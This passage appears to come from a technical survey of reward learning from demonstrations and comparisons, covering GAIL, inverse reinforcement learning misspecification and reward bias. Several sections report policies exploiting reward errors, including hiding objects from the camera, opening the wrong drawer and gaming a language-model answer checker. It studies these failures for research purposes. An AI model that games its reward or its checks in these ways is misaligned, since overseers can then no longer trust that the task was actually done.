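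The expert evidence may also contain things the observer would reject, such as a clumsy demonstration or a mislabelled picture. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct measures of a classifier's performance when some labelled positives are really negative, if the relevant proportions are known. The correction matters even when every example is good. Suppose half of the agent's states are good and a discriminator predicts the observer's judgement perfectly. If we test it on equal numbers of examples and agent states, and count every agent state as a negative, its measured accuracy is only 75%.

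### What the observer sees and judges

A person who supplies examples may see the scene from a different viewpoint than the agent does. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided this problem by giving AGILE a picture of the whole grid. They note that in a three-dimensional world, the expert's pictures would differ in perspective from the agent's, and the agent's own body might appear in its view. The discriminator would have to learn to ignore both differences.

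The model may also lack information that the observer has. In one of Xu and Denil's comparisons, an agent trained on a reward model without their correction learned to hide all the objects from the camera during the stacking task, and the model still predicted a high reward. Someone standing next to the robot would have seen that the objects were not stacked.

Differences in perception affect teaching between people too. *Show or Tell?* reports a cooperative game in which the teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. This mismatch hurt teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

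Even with a perfect view, a person may be judging something the model doesn't score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the example of a small grid where an agent can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going around it. Both routes end in the same state. If the observer cares about the route, approval of a state s is an average over the histories h that lead to it:

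A(s) = Σ P(h|s) · A(h)

Suppose the agent crosses the rug in 10% of its runs and the observer rejects exactly those runs. The observer approves 90% of the runs that reach the goal, so a reward based on the final state gives the agent no reason to avoid the rug. If crossing the rug is a shortcut, further training will encourage the agent to take it. Once every run crosses the rug, the observer rejects all of them, although the final state is the same as before.

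GAIL's discriminator could detect the problem because it also scores the step onto the rug. But a human judging that step in isolation would have to guess what the agent would do next.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A method may recover an expert's motives exactly and still predict an observer's judgement poorly. For example, a driver in a hurry may leave a small gap to the next car, and a passenger may object. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by putting the same people in the roles of driver and passenger.

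Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through four of its traffic situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. To keep the students from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles in the steering. They measured how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

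Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to believe that the style they liked was theirs. In each situation, between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. Perceived style correlated more strongly with preferred style (0.86) than with actual style (0.40).

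If GAIL had trained on these recordings, it would have learned to drive the way the participants drove, but many of them would have preferred a different driving style. More recordings wouldn't have revealed that preference. An interview might also have misled an engineer, since people who say they want a car that drives like them may be wrong about how they drive.

The study is small, and its statistical test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as separate observations. The simulator didn't move, which may have affected participants' sense of speed, and they could only choose the best of four styles. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations, and in another the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. One passenger said of their own recorded driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".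 People wanted different things in different situations, so a fixed adjustment towards caution would not have been enough.

### How people act when they are teaching

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of a cook who makes a point of washing their hands in front of a beginner after touching raw chicken. (The first author is Mark Ho, not the Jonathan Ho who co-invented GAIL.) They model a teacher who chooses a trajectory j according to how well it would lead an observer to the true reward R:

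P(show j | R) = P(observer infers R | j)^α / Σ P(observer infers R | j′)^α

The sum runs over the available trajectories, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally short, but one also leads towards another possible goal. An observer would guess the right goal with probability 0.6 after seeing the ambiguous route and 0.9 after seeing the clear one. Someone simply doing the task might take either route. A teacher with α = 1 takes the clear route 60% of the time, and one with α = 4 takes it 84% of the time.

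In the first of two online experiments, each with about 60 people, participants moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one if a partner could learn the goal from watching them. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants showing a partner the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach it.

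The second experiment used coloured tiles that were either safe or cost points. Participants who were showing went out of their way to step on different safe colours, and some walked in loops. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups scored about equally well. When Ho and colleagues gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the recordings of people who were showing.

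The detours help a method that infers a reward from the tile colours. GAIL, however, matches the expert's visits, so it would learn to walk in loops too. An observer who only wants the agent to reach the goal might find this behaviour strange.

Examples chosen to teach are also not a random sample. Ho and colleagues point out that 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely as random draws from a list of even numbers, but that a good teacher would choose the second set. A person who is asked for pictures of an L might likewise choose unusual ones to show how much variation is acceptable. AGILE's examples would then cover more of the acceptable arrangements, but would no longer reflect how often each kind of L occurs among them.

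### Several kinds of evidence about one reward

Demonstrations are only one way people reveal what they want. Jeon and colleagues propose treating many kinds of human behaviour as a *reward-rational choice*, in which the person picks from a set of options and is more likely to pick one that leads to higher reward. A *grounding* translates each option into what the robot would do. The probability of a choice follows the soft-optimal expert's formula, with the reward of the whole resulting run in place of Q(s, a) and β in place of 1/σ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The table shows what several kinds of evidence would imply if the person made no mistakes.

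| Evidence | What the person chose from | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs shown | The chosen run is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | All runs the person could have performed | The demonstrated run is at least as good as all of them |
| Correction by hand | All the ways of pushing the robot | The adjusted run is at least as good as any other push would have given |
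| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there is at least as good as carrying on |
| Praise | Praise or punishment | The run is at least as good as the person expected |

Studies show that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. A person may praise a clumsy robot for something that would disappoint them a month later. A program that treats praise as a fixed score will interpret these responses as contradictory, even though the person has only raised their standards.

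We can describe AGILE's evidence in the same way. Someone who provides a goal-state example chooses it from all possible arrangements. If correct arrangements have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the formula makes every correct arrangement equally likely to be chosen. This is the fair-sample assumption again, and it fails if people favour the middle of the grid.

The formula also depends on knowing what the person could have chosen. Suppose three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the driver doesn't know that the best one exists. The driver will usually take the second-best route, and a model that includes all three as options will count this as evidence that the second-best route is better than the best. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk for demonstrations, where the options aren't listed on a screen as they are in a comparison.

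### Asking the observer directly

Comparisons let us ask for the observer's verdict instead of inferring it from an expert. They can also resolve some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. In the two-button building, the expert's behaviour fitted the room reward and the button reward equally well. Suppose we ask an observer to choose between a short clip of the agent in room A and one in room B. With β = 1, the room reward predicts a preference for room A 73% of the time, while the button reward predicts an even split. With enough answers, we could tell which reward is right.

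*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards are weighted sums of features, a full set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. This is because people can compare any two runs, while demonstrations and corrections only compare runs with the same starting state. A single comparison can still reveal less than a single demonstration. In the rug example, comparing two routes to the goal shows only that the observer dislikes the rug. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have gone elsewhere.

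Short clips can mislead, though. If one clip shows the agent pressing button 1 and the other shows it pressing button 2, a viewer who knows the building will prefer button 1 because of where it leads. A method that assumes the viewer judged only what was in the clip will then reward the button press itself. A comparison also doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. An observer may consistently prefer one broken L to another, but AGILE has to detect when the L is finished.

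Researchers often choose comparisons because they assume people find them easier than giving numerical scores, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparison questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while people who corrected a robot by moving its arm rated it at 31.7. The study found no sign that comparisons required more mental effort, but the ratings came from separate groups of 12 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

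People's judgements can also differ from a programmed reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's programmed score displayed above it to help with close decisions. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. If the aim is to estimate human approval, we should count these answers as evidence rather than mistakes. Showing the scores probably made such disagreements rarer, so the answers aren't quite independent of the programmed reward.

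Another option is to ask people to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared people's written descriptions of their preferences with their choices in an online experiment with financial incentives. An AI system predicted preferences better from the choices, mainly because participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. The gap almost disappeared for participants whose descriptions resembled ones written by an AI. Results varied a lot between people, so choices may not be the better source for everyone.

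Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the question expected to reveal the most about the reward, allowing for the human time it takes. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best source when little was known, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. To combine the two, they multiply the probabilities of all the observations. For Basu's drivers, a hundred recordings of ordinary driving could then outweigh ten answers about how they want to be driven. Giving the recordings a lower β would reduce their influence, but β describes random mistakes, and these drivers' own driving differed consistently from how they wanted to be driven. The model would need a separate term for that difference, which could be estimated only with their answers.

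## What if the expert does not act as the method assumes?

To infer what people want from what they do, a method has to assume how their wants lead to their actions, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, participants in Basu's study often wanted to be driven differently from how they drove. A wrong assumption does little harm if we only want to imitate the expert, but it matters when we use the learned reward in a new environment or treat it as an estimate of what a person would approve of.

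Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a description a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), so it contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases. The perfect expert and the soft-optimal expert are both planners. Even when we know the planner, many rewards can fit the same behaviour, as in the two-button building. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can learn when we don't know the planner either.

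### One habit, three explanations

Suppose someone in the two-button building always presses button 1, and so always goes to room A. At least three kinds of person would do this.

| Person | How they choose | Reward for being in room A | What they would want an agent to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Take the action with the highest return | 1 | Go to room A |
| Anti-rational | Take the action with the lowest return | −1 | Stay out of room A |
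| Indifferent | Press button 1 out of habit | 0 | Anything |

Each explanation predicts every press correctly, so longer recordings don't help. Swapping the wires helps only a little. If the person switches to button 2, we can rule out a habit of pressing button 1, but not a habit of pressing whichever button leads to room A, and the rational and the anti-rational person would both switch too.

No change to the building can distinguish between those two, because if we reverse the sign of the reward and also replace "highest" with "lowest", the policy stays the same. Watching an expert in a second environment told us a lot in the earlier example, but only because we had already assumed that the expert prefers higher rewards.

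Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can explain any policy if we are free to choose the planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever the reward is. They then apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much an agent could lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could. In the building, an agent that tosses a coin in the hall loses half as much as one that always picks the wrong button, and no other policy has a better worst case.

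### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that produces both. If a pair fits a person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives that person's policy. The program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.

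Some useless explanations come very close to this limit. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million characters long. We can turn it into a full explanation by adding one line that sets the reward to zero and another that makes the planner return the person's policy regardless of the reward. With a few more characters, we could instead set the reward to 1 for whatever the person does in each state and have the planner choose the action with the highest immediate reward, which would imply that the person never makes a mistake.

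The explanation we would consider right is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture.

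The argument about the sign of the reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the right explanation only slightly longer, however long it is to begin with. A preference for short programs therefore gives almost no reason to think that a person wants something rather than wants to avoid it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

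### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in everyday life people work out what others want without much trouble, and often agree about it. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think that a small set of them, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer the rest.

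We have to assume that people pursue what they want more often than they avoid it, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. We also have to assume that they choose with consequences in mind, at least outside habits and reflexes, which rules out the indifferent explanation. We need limits on the mistakes people make, because if forgetting, delay and confusion can take any form in any situation, we can dismiss any choice as a mistake. Finally, we need some idea of which wants are plausible, so that wanting to be in a room counts as more likely than wanting to press a particular button.

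The soft-optimal model assumes that people favour better outcomes and think about consequences. It also assumes that all mistakes are random, which is the assumption that most clearly conflicts with what psychologists have found.

But people don't agree on all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Two engineers with different but defensible assumptions could therefore infer different rewards from the same recordings.

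Evidence about how a person thinks could settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been playing as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief.

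If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided we knew what the variables meant. If she were human, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. We would still have to assume that she isn't anti-rational.

### When the expert is mistaken or puts things off

Alice is an unusual case, but ordinary false beliefs cause the same confusion. Steinhardt and Evans discuss several in an essay on *misspecified* models, which are models that rule out the truth. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew it was closed has to infer another motive, such as enjoying the walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to want to reset it. If we wrongly believe that a person could have taken some action, we may conclude that they value not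 taking it.

An expert's false belief can reverse the learned reward. Suppose the electrician swaps the wires in the two-button building, but nobody tells the soft-optimal expert, who wants to be in room A. Until the expert notices, they press button 1 as often as before, 71% of the time, and usually end up in room B. A learner that is given the new wiring and assumes the expert knows about it will infer that room B is worth 1 more than room A.

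Adding the recordings from before the swap leads to a different mistake. The expert appears to favour button 1 equally under both wirings, so a learner that allows rewards for actions will conclude that the rooms are equally good and that the expert likes button 1. When the expert's beliefs were correct, observing both wirings identified the true reward.

Limited planning is another source of error. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it at once or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans compare a model that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes with one that also allows *hyperbolic discounting*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a cost or benefit counts for much less when it is delayed from today to tomorrow, but only a little less when it is delayed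 from one distant day to the next.

To see why someone like this delays, suppose the work has a reward of −1, finishing it brings a reward of 4 on day ten, and anything d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Working today counts as −1, while working tomorrow counts as only −0.5. The reward for finishing comes on day ten either way, so on each of the first eight days she would rather start tomorrow. On day nine she can't delay any longer. The reward for finishing is now one day away and worth 2 to her, so she does the work.

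After six days of delay in the simulation, the model without discounting inferred with high confidence that the person valued finishing the task less than avoiding the work. When she did finish it, that model attributed the whole sequence to large random errors, and its estimate returned roughly to where it started. The model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never inferred with high confidence that she didn't care about finishing the task, but it had an advantage because the researchers had included the right bias among its options.

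A method can also misread long-term plans while predicting behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could do better, but small errors elsewhere could easily outweigh that 1% gain. High predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. Detecting such a goal requires long records of the same person, but most available data are short snapshots of many people, or long records that cover only what people do online.

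AGILE's goal-state examples avoid some of these problems. Someone who supplies a picture of a finished L doesn't have to plan a route or start on time, so procrastination can't distort the picture, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

No model of a person is exactly right, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this for three standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data. The learner finds a reward under which its modelled expert would behave as the real expert does. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

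Their three models are the perfect expert, the soft-optimal expert, and the *Boltzmann-rational expert*. The last two both take better actions exponentially more often. The Boltzmann-rational expert rates each action as if all later choices will be perfect, while the soft-optimal expert includes future entropy in the rating and so values having many options.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
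|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Any, as long as the real expert takes the best actions most often in every state and every action sometimes | Only a wrong amount of randomness |
| Soft-optimal expert | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong amount of randomness |

Of the three models, the Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about the expert. If the real expert's mistakes never make a worse action more common than the best one, the learner can be quite wrong about how the mistakes arise and still find the right policy. The procrastinator does not meet this condition, because she takes the worse action on eight days out of nine.

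Whether the expert is modelled as Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal can change the learned reward. Suppose room A has one door back to the hall and room B has ten identical ones. A Boltzmann-rational person with σ = 1, for whom room B is worth 0.5 more than room A, presses button 2, for room B, 61% of the time. A learner that assumes a soft-optimal expert adds a bonus of log 10 ≈ 2.3 to room B's value for its choice of doors. Because 61% is lower than this bonus alone would predict, the learner infers that room A is worth 1.8 more, if rewards depend only on the room. An agent that maximises this reward will always go to room A.

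Skalse and Abate also show that, for nearly any natural model of the expert, a wrong discount or a wrong model of the environment removes the guarantee. They find the result for the discount surprising, because researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily.

For example, suppose a person can have a coffee worth 1 now or a meal worth 4 in three steps, and discounts with γ = 0.5. The meal is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 at the moment of choice, so with σ = 1 the person picks it 38% of the time. If we know the value of the coffee but assume that γ is 0.9, we will estimate that the meal is worth 0.69. An agent that uses this estimate and can fetch either one immediately will bring the coffee. If we assume that γ is 0.55, we will estimate 3.0, which is too low, but the agent will still bring the meal.

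The theorems require the best policies or the ranking to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount or the environment model to do little damage. However, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how large the error in the reward can become, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

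This can happen in the soft-optimal model, for example, because its rewards depend on the logarithm of each action's probability. Whether someone takes an action once in 1,000 choices or once in 100,000 makes almost no difference to their observed behaviour, but the logarithms of those probabilities differ by 4.6, more than five times the gap of 0.9 that made the expert prefer button 1. If the rare choices are slips of the finger, the learned reward will contain a large error that matters only where the action has different consequences.

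*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis of wrong models of the expert to broader classes of model and to transfer between environments.

### Learning how people decide

We can try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues that inferred specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, together with the person's preferences. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019) aimed to learn the planner without a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann say the method starts with a flexible planner that behaves like a noisily rational person, then adjusts it to fit someone who is systematically irrational. They call this a promising first try. Its starting point assumes that people are roughly rational.

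The same work also trained the planner with supervised learning, which needs examples where the reward is already known. In the building, we could pay someone for each visit to room A and watch what they do. An anti-rational person would avoid room A. We could then use what we learned about their decisions to interpret their unpaid choices. But this assumes that they want the money and that they make paid and unpaid decisions in the same way.

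### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

Economists have studied the case where the person is rational given their beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that this case has many more unknowns than behaviour can determine. In the three-cell corridor, for example, a policy is three numbers, the chance of going right in each cell. The unknowns are six rewards, a discount and twelve numbers for the person's beliefs about where each move leads.

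In the two-button building, beliefs and preferences combine in a simple way. Suppose the expert believes that each button leads to its usual room with probability q and to the other room otherwise. If the expert cares only about the rooms, pressing button 1 71% of the time implies

r(A) − r(B) = 1/(2q − 1)

If the expert is certain of the wiring, q is 1 and room A is worth 1 more than room B. If q is 0.75, room A must be worth 2 more, because a less certain expert needs a stronger preference to choose button 1 as often. If q is 0, the expert has the wiring backwards and room B is worth 1 more.

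Economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from recorded transitions. With rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward, they can also infer the discount from behaviour. Rational expectations may not hold for the expert whose building has just been rewired, because that expert may still believe the old probabilities.

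Others fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances. This works for tennis because the aim is hardly in doubt. For a task without a written reward, we would need to get other evidence about beliefs, for example by asking the expert which room each button leads to.

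### Using experts who are known to be imperfect

Another approach avoids modelling mistakes and only limits how costly they are. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit εₖ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward that satisfies

(best possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ

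for all the demonstrators at once. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set.

Which rewards stay in the set depends on the limit placed on the expert's loss. Suppose someone goes to room A on 71% of visits, and the rewards for the rooms lie between 0 and 1. If room A is worth 1 and room B 0, the person loses 0.29 per visit compared with always choosing room A. A limit of 0.3 keeps this true reward in the set, along with others that favour room B by up to 0.42. A limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward. Setting a limit is another normative assumption, since it amounts to claiming that the person does reasonably well by their own standards.

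Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover suitable rewards under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and the limits are small. The second allows all the demonstrators to be poor, but they must cover enough situations, and their limits must be tight enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one. Even then, the set can contain useless rewards, such as one that gives everything the same value. The researchers therefore choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse.

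One experiment tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. The measure was how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under the learned reward, so lower is better. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to reward what demonstrators do most often, and at any given portal nearly all of them did the wrong thing.

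This is good evidence that people with different weaknesses can correct one another, if their limits are right. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, which requires some independent measure of performance.

Engineers who can change the environment can also let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert performs next, such as the friction of an object that a robot has to move. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the learner pick the conditions expected to reveal most about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods needed. The main results assume a soft-optimal expert whose randomness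 is known, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

If the expert departs from this model, Villin and colleagues report that the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. This is consistent with the large errors that Skalse and Abate found, because Villin and colleagues measure lost return, not error in the reward. Their bound is useful when the expert makes small mistakes, but it offers little protection when the expert doesn't know about the rewiring. That expert goes to the wrong room 71% of the time and would keep misleading the learner however many demonstrations the learner requested.

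## Which errors in the learned reward does the policy exploit?

A learned reward will contain some errors even when the expert behaves exactly as the method assumes. The harm an error does depends on whether the policy finds it. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000 and makes no other mistakes, and an untrained robot succeeds by luck once in 10,000 attempts. The classifier judges 99.9% of the attempts correctly, but it accepts about ten failures for every success. Reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more common, so at first it mostly reinforces failures.

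### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of an attempt against an instruction, and which stayed frozen during training. At the start, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training instead on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error.

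An engineer who had tested Robometer beforehand would probably have trusted it. On the initial policy's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. The figure was 54%, barely better than chance, for wrong-drawer failures, but these made up only 17% of the failures and hardly affected the average.

Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores no higher than success. For example, if successes and wrong-drawer failures both score high enough to double their weight relative to the other failures, successes rise to 26% of outcomes and wrong-drawer failures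 to 21%.

The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of objects would mislead a robot in a stacking task. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement but not in the other two. The drawer policies had the same fault on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

To exploit an error, the policy also has to be able to reach it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic checkers for language models' answers, reports that a false positive for the word "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a false positive for answers that open with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time, because the advantage was too small. These checkers weren't learned from demonstrations,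 but a policy trained on a discriminator searches for reward in the same way.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is positive for every input. Some researchers use log D instead, which is always negative. The sign matters when an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls or reaches its goal. The agent effectively receives zero reward after the end, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one.

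If D is 0.5 at every step, the reward −log(1 − D) gives a 10-step episode a return of 6.9 and a 100-step episode a return of 69.3. With log D as the reward, the returns are −6.9 and −69.3. An agent can therefore improve its return just by making episodes longer under the first reward or shorter under the second.

Even a discriminator that ranks behaviour correctly may not prevent this. In the invented example below, D is highest for the agent that completes the task. The last column uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

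| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | Total of −log(1 − D) | Total of log D | Total of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 10 | 0.8 | 16.1 | −2.2 | 13.9 |
| Loiters until time runs out | 100 | 0.3 | 35.7 | −120.4 | −84.7 |
| Fails at once, ending the episode | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

The positive reward favours loitering and the negative one favours failing at once. Only the difference favours completing the task.

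In the corridor with the charger, every policy's discounted visits add up to 10, so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. When episodes can end early, the total differs between policies, and adding a constant favours longer episodes if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives a small example. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing, so it collects the reward for the first move twice. The best discriminator for this agent outputs 0.5 for the first move, 2/3 for the last and 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99, the agent's route earns a discounted return of 2.44, while the expert's earns 1.78.

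The same paper tested the bias on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 and used no demonstrations. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Some of GAIL's success on this benchmark may therefore come from the sign of its reward, but the discriminator also added a good deal, since GAIL scored 3,614 with it in 2016.

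The positive sign of the reward −log(1 − D) did harm on a task where a simulated arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset, but the agent trained with this reward failed completely.

"Discriminator-Actor-Critic" fixes this by adding an extra state that the agent enters when the episode ends, and learning a reward for it as for any other state. If the time limit is 100 steps, an expert who finishes in 10 spends the other 90 in the extra state, so the discriminator gives that state a high value while the agent is still putting off the end of the episode. Once the agent matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, and the 100 steps earn a total reward of 69.3 no matter how many of them come after the episode ends. With this change, the arm learned the task quickly.

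*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) recommends the reward log D − log(1 − D) instead. The paper compares the rewards on five small grid tasks, with a trained program as the expert. In the last three tasks, an episode can also end in failure. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D with D fixed at 0.5 | Extra state | Difference |
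|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a square | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square | 0% | 100% | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0% | 83% | 0% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach a square without touching lava | 0% | 85% | 65% | 76% | 97% |

An agent can solve the first task with no learned reward, because finishing is the only way to stop the penalties. The extra-state method did poorly on the door tasks, probably because the agent enters the same state whichever door it opens. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of that method, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

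Their argument that the difference is unbiased assumes a discriminator that always gives a positive reward for the expert's action and an equal penalty for any other. "Discriminator-Actor-Critic" points out that an untrained agent is easy to recognise, so D starts below 0.5 almost everywhere and the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode early. The grid results suggest that an agent can often get past this stage, at least when an expert needs only about ten steps.

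### Background, lighting and starting positions

Suppose a person records all the demonstrations in daylight and the robot practises under a lamp. While the robot is clumsy, the discriminator can use either the movement or the light to tell the robot's frames from the person's. Once the robot moves like the person, only the light differs. The best discriminator then gives D = 0 to every frame filmed under the lamp, so the reward, −log(1 − D), is zero whatever the robot does.

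In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL with a few improvements could lift a red block, but it failed when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations.

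Two tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers recorded 25 more demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. It scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them. In the second, the researchers started the robot's practice episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. The robot then learned much better.

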